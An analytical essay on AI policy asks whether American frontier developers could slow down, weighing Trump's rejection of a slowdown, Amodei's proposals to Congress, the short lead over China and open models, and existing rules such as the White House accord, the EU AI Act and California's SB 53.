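President Trump rejected a slowdown because he thinks China would use it to catch up. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he told reporters, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Congress has not intervened, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the response outside Anthropic to Amodei's proposals as chilly.

Money is part of the reason for this political refusal. Axios estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. A president who slowed the industry would risk reducing voters' savings, and nobody could prove that the slowdown had prevented a disaster.

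David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their call for a slowdown was just a bid for rules that favoured them. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a developer can sincerely want a common rule without being willing to follow it alone, just as someone can want everyone's taxes to go up without voluntarily paying more. Sacks's argument is stronger for steps that a developer can take without losing much business, such as admitting evaluators.

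### China and the size of the American lead

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Freedom Bunker quotes his estimate that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

If American AI developers slow down alone, they can't gain more time than the length of their lead before Chinese developers catch up. Suppose the Americans are nine months ahead and cut their pace by half, while Chinese developers carry on as before. The lead shrinks by half a month each month and is gone after 18 months. In that time the Americans do nine months' worth of work, so they delay their progress by nine months. If they stopped completely, the lead would be gone in nine months, and the delay would again be nine months.

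A lead of 6 to 12 months is therefore too short for the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants, except at the top of the range. He would need China's cooperation or a longer lead. He asks the US government to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, and stop companies from training models on the outputs of American ones. Mowshowitz thinks Chinese developers would struggle to push the frontier forward themselves once they had caught up, so the lead may be safer than the calculation suggests.

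But measures that lengthen the lead over China make its cooperation harder to get. China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as accusing Washington of seeking "regulatory monopolies". If Chinese officials think a slowdown is meant to keep their country behind, they have little reason to join it. Amodei welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the two governments set up in September. The hotline doesn't slow AI development, but it could give the governments some practice in sharing information.

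The obstacle to a joint slowdown is more political and military than commercial. Chinese developers also want customers, but Trump and Amodei are mainly worried about what an authoritarian government might do with the best model.

### Open models

If every closed developer slowed down together, customers could still download an open model. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four months, so closed developers could delay for only about that long before customers had a free alternative of the same quality. That is even less time than they would have under Amodei's figure for China.

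This obstacle is commercial, and a rule that covers only the largest American companies wouldn't remove it. A government could restrict open models, but it can't recall one that people have already copied. Willison notes that Anthropic didn't sign a July letter in favour of open models but says it has never called for a ban on them. Anthropic wants a crackdown on those who train models on its outputs in bulk. That would slow the open developers who rely on this method, but others could take the lead within a few months.

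### Rules that already apply

Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Amodei supports it but warns that one company breaking its word could endanger the public. The accord doesn't change the incentive to go first, because a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment. Good auditors could still help if the developers are in an assurance game, where each prefers to comply as long as the others do.

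The EU has more power. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and restrict it or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue rate. These rules reduce the reward for being first to sell an unsafe model in Europe. They have much less effect on a developer that trains a model in the United States and uses it only for its own research.

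American states mainly require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire an outside auditor. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. Disclosure might embarrass a careless developer or help someone sue it, but a company that expects to gain billions from being first is unlikely to wait because it has to report.

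The restrictions that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use for several weeks probably changed developers' incentives more than any of these. A developer gains less from being first with a dangerous capability if officials may then take the model off the market. But Nolan reports that the Trump administration acted with few rules and little transparency, so developers couldn't easily predict what would lead to a restriction. Like the European rules, such restrictions apply to a model's use, not its training.

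### Whether common rules would protect the leaders

Leading companies may like regulation because it burdens their challengers more. In Freedom Bunker's article, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that large developers can afford many lawyers, so they would end up writing the rules and using them to keep new competitors out. He adds that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down.

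In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and about to sell shares when it asked for a slowdown. He doesn't think the leading company should set the pace. This objection applies less to Amodei's second essay, which asks Congress to set the rules, though Anthropic would surely have a lot of influence over them.

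Amodei acknowledges that people accuse him of wanting rules that protect his company. His best answer is the proposal itself, which would leave states free to pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. A company looking for protection would normally want one lenient federal law to replace stricter state laws, and immunity from lawsuits if it complied.

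Some of his proposals would also hold back a leader more than its followers. Anthropic's waiting period applies only to new models that advance the frontier. A similar law would delay whichever company was ahead, while others could use their models immediately and close the gap. Compulsory testing and embedded evaluators could instead favor the leader, because a company with a few dozen employees would find them much harder to afford. Lawmakers could exempt small developers until their models approached the frontier. If Anthropic opposed such an exemption, the suspicion would look much more reasonable.
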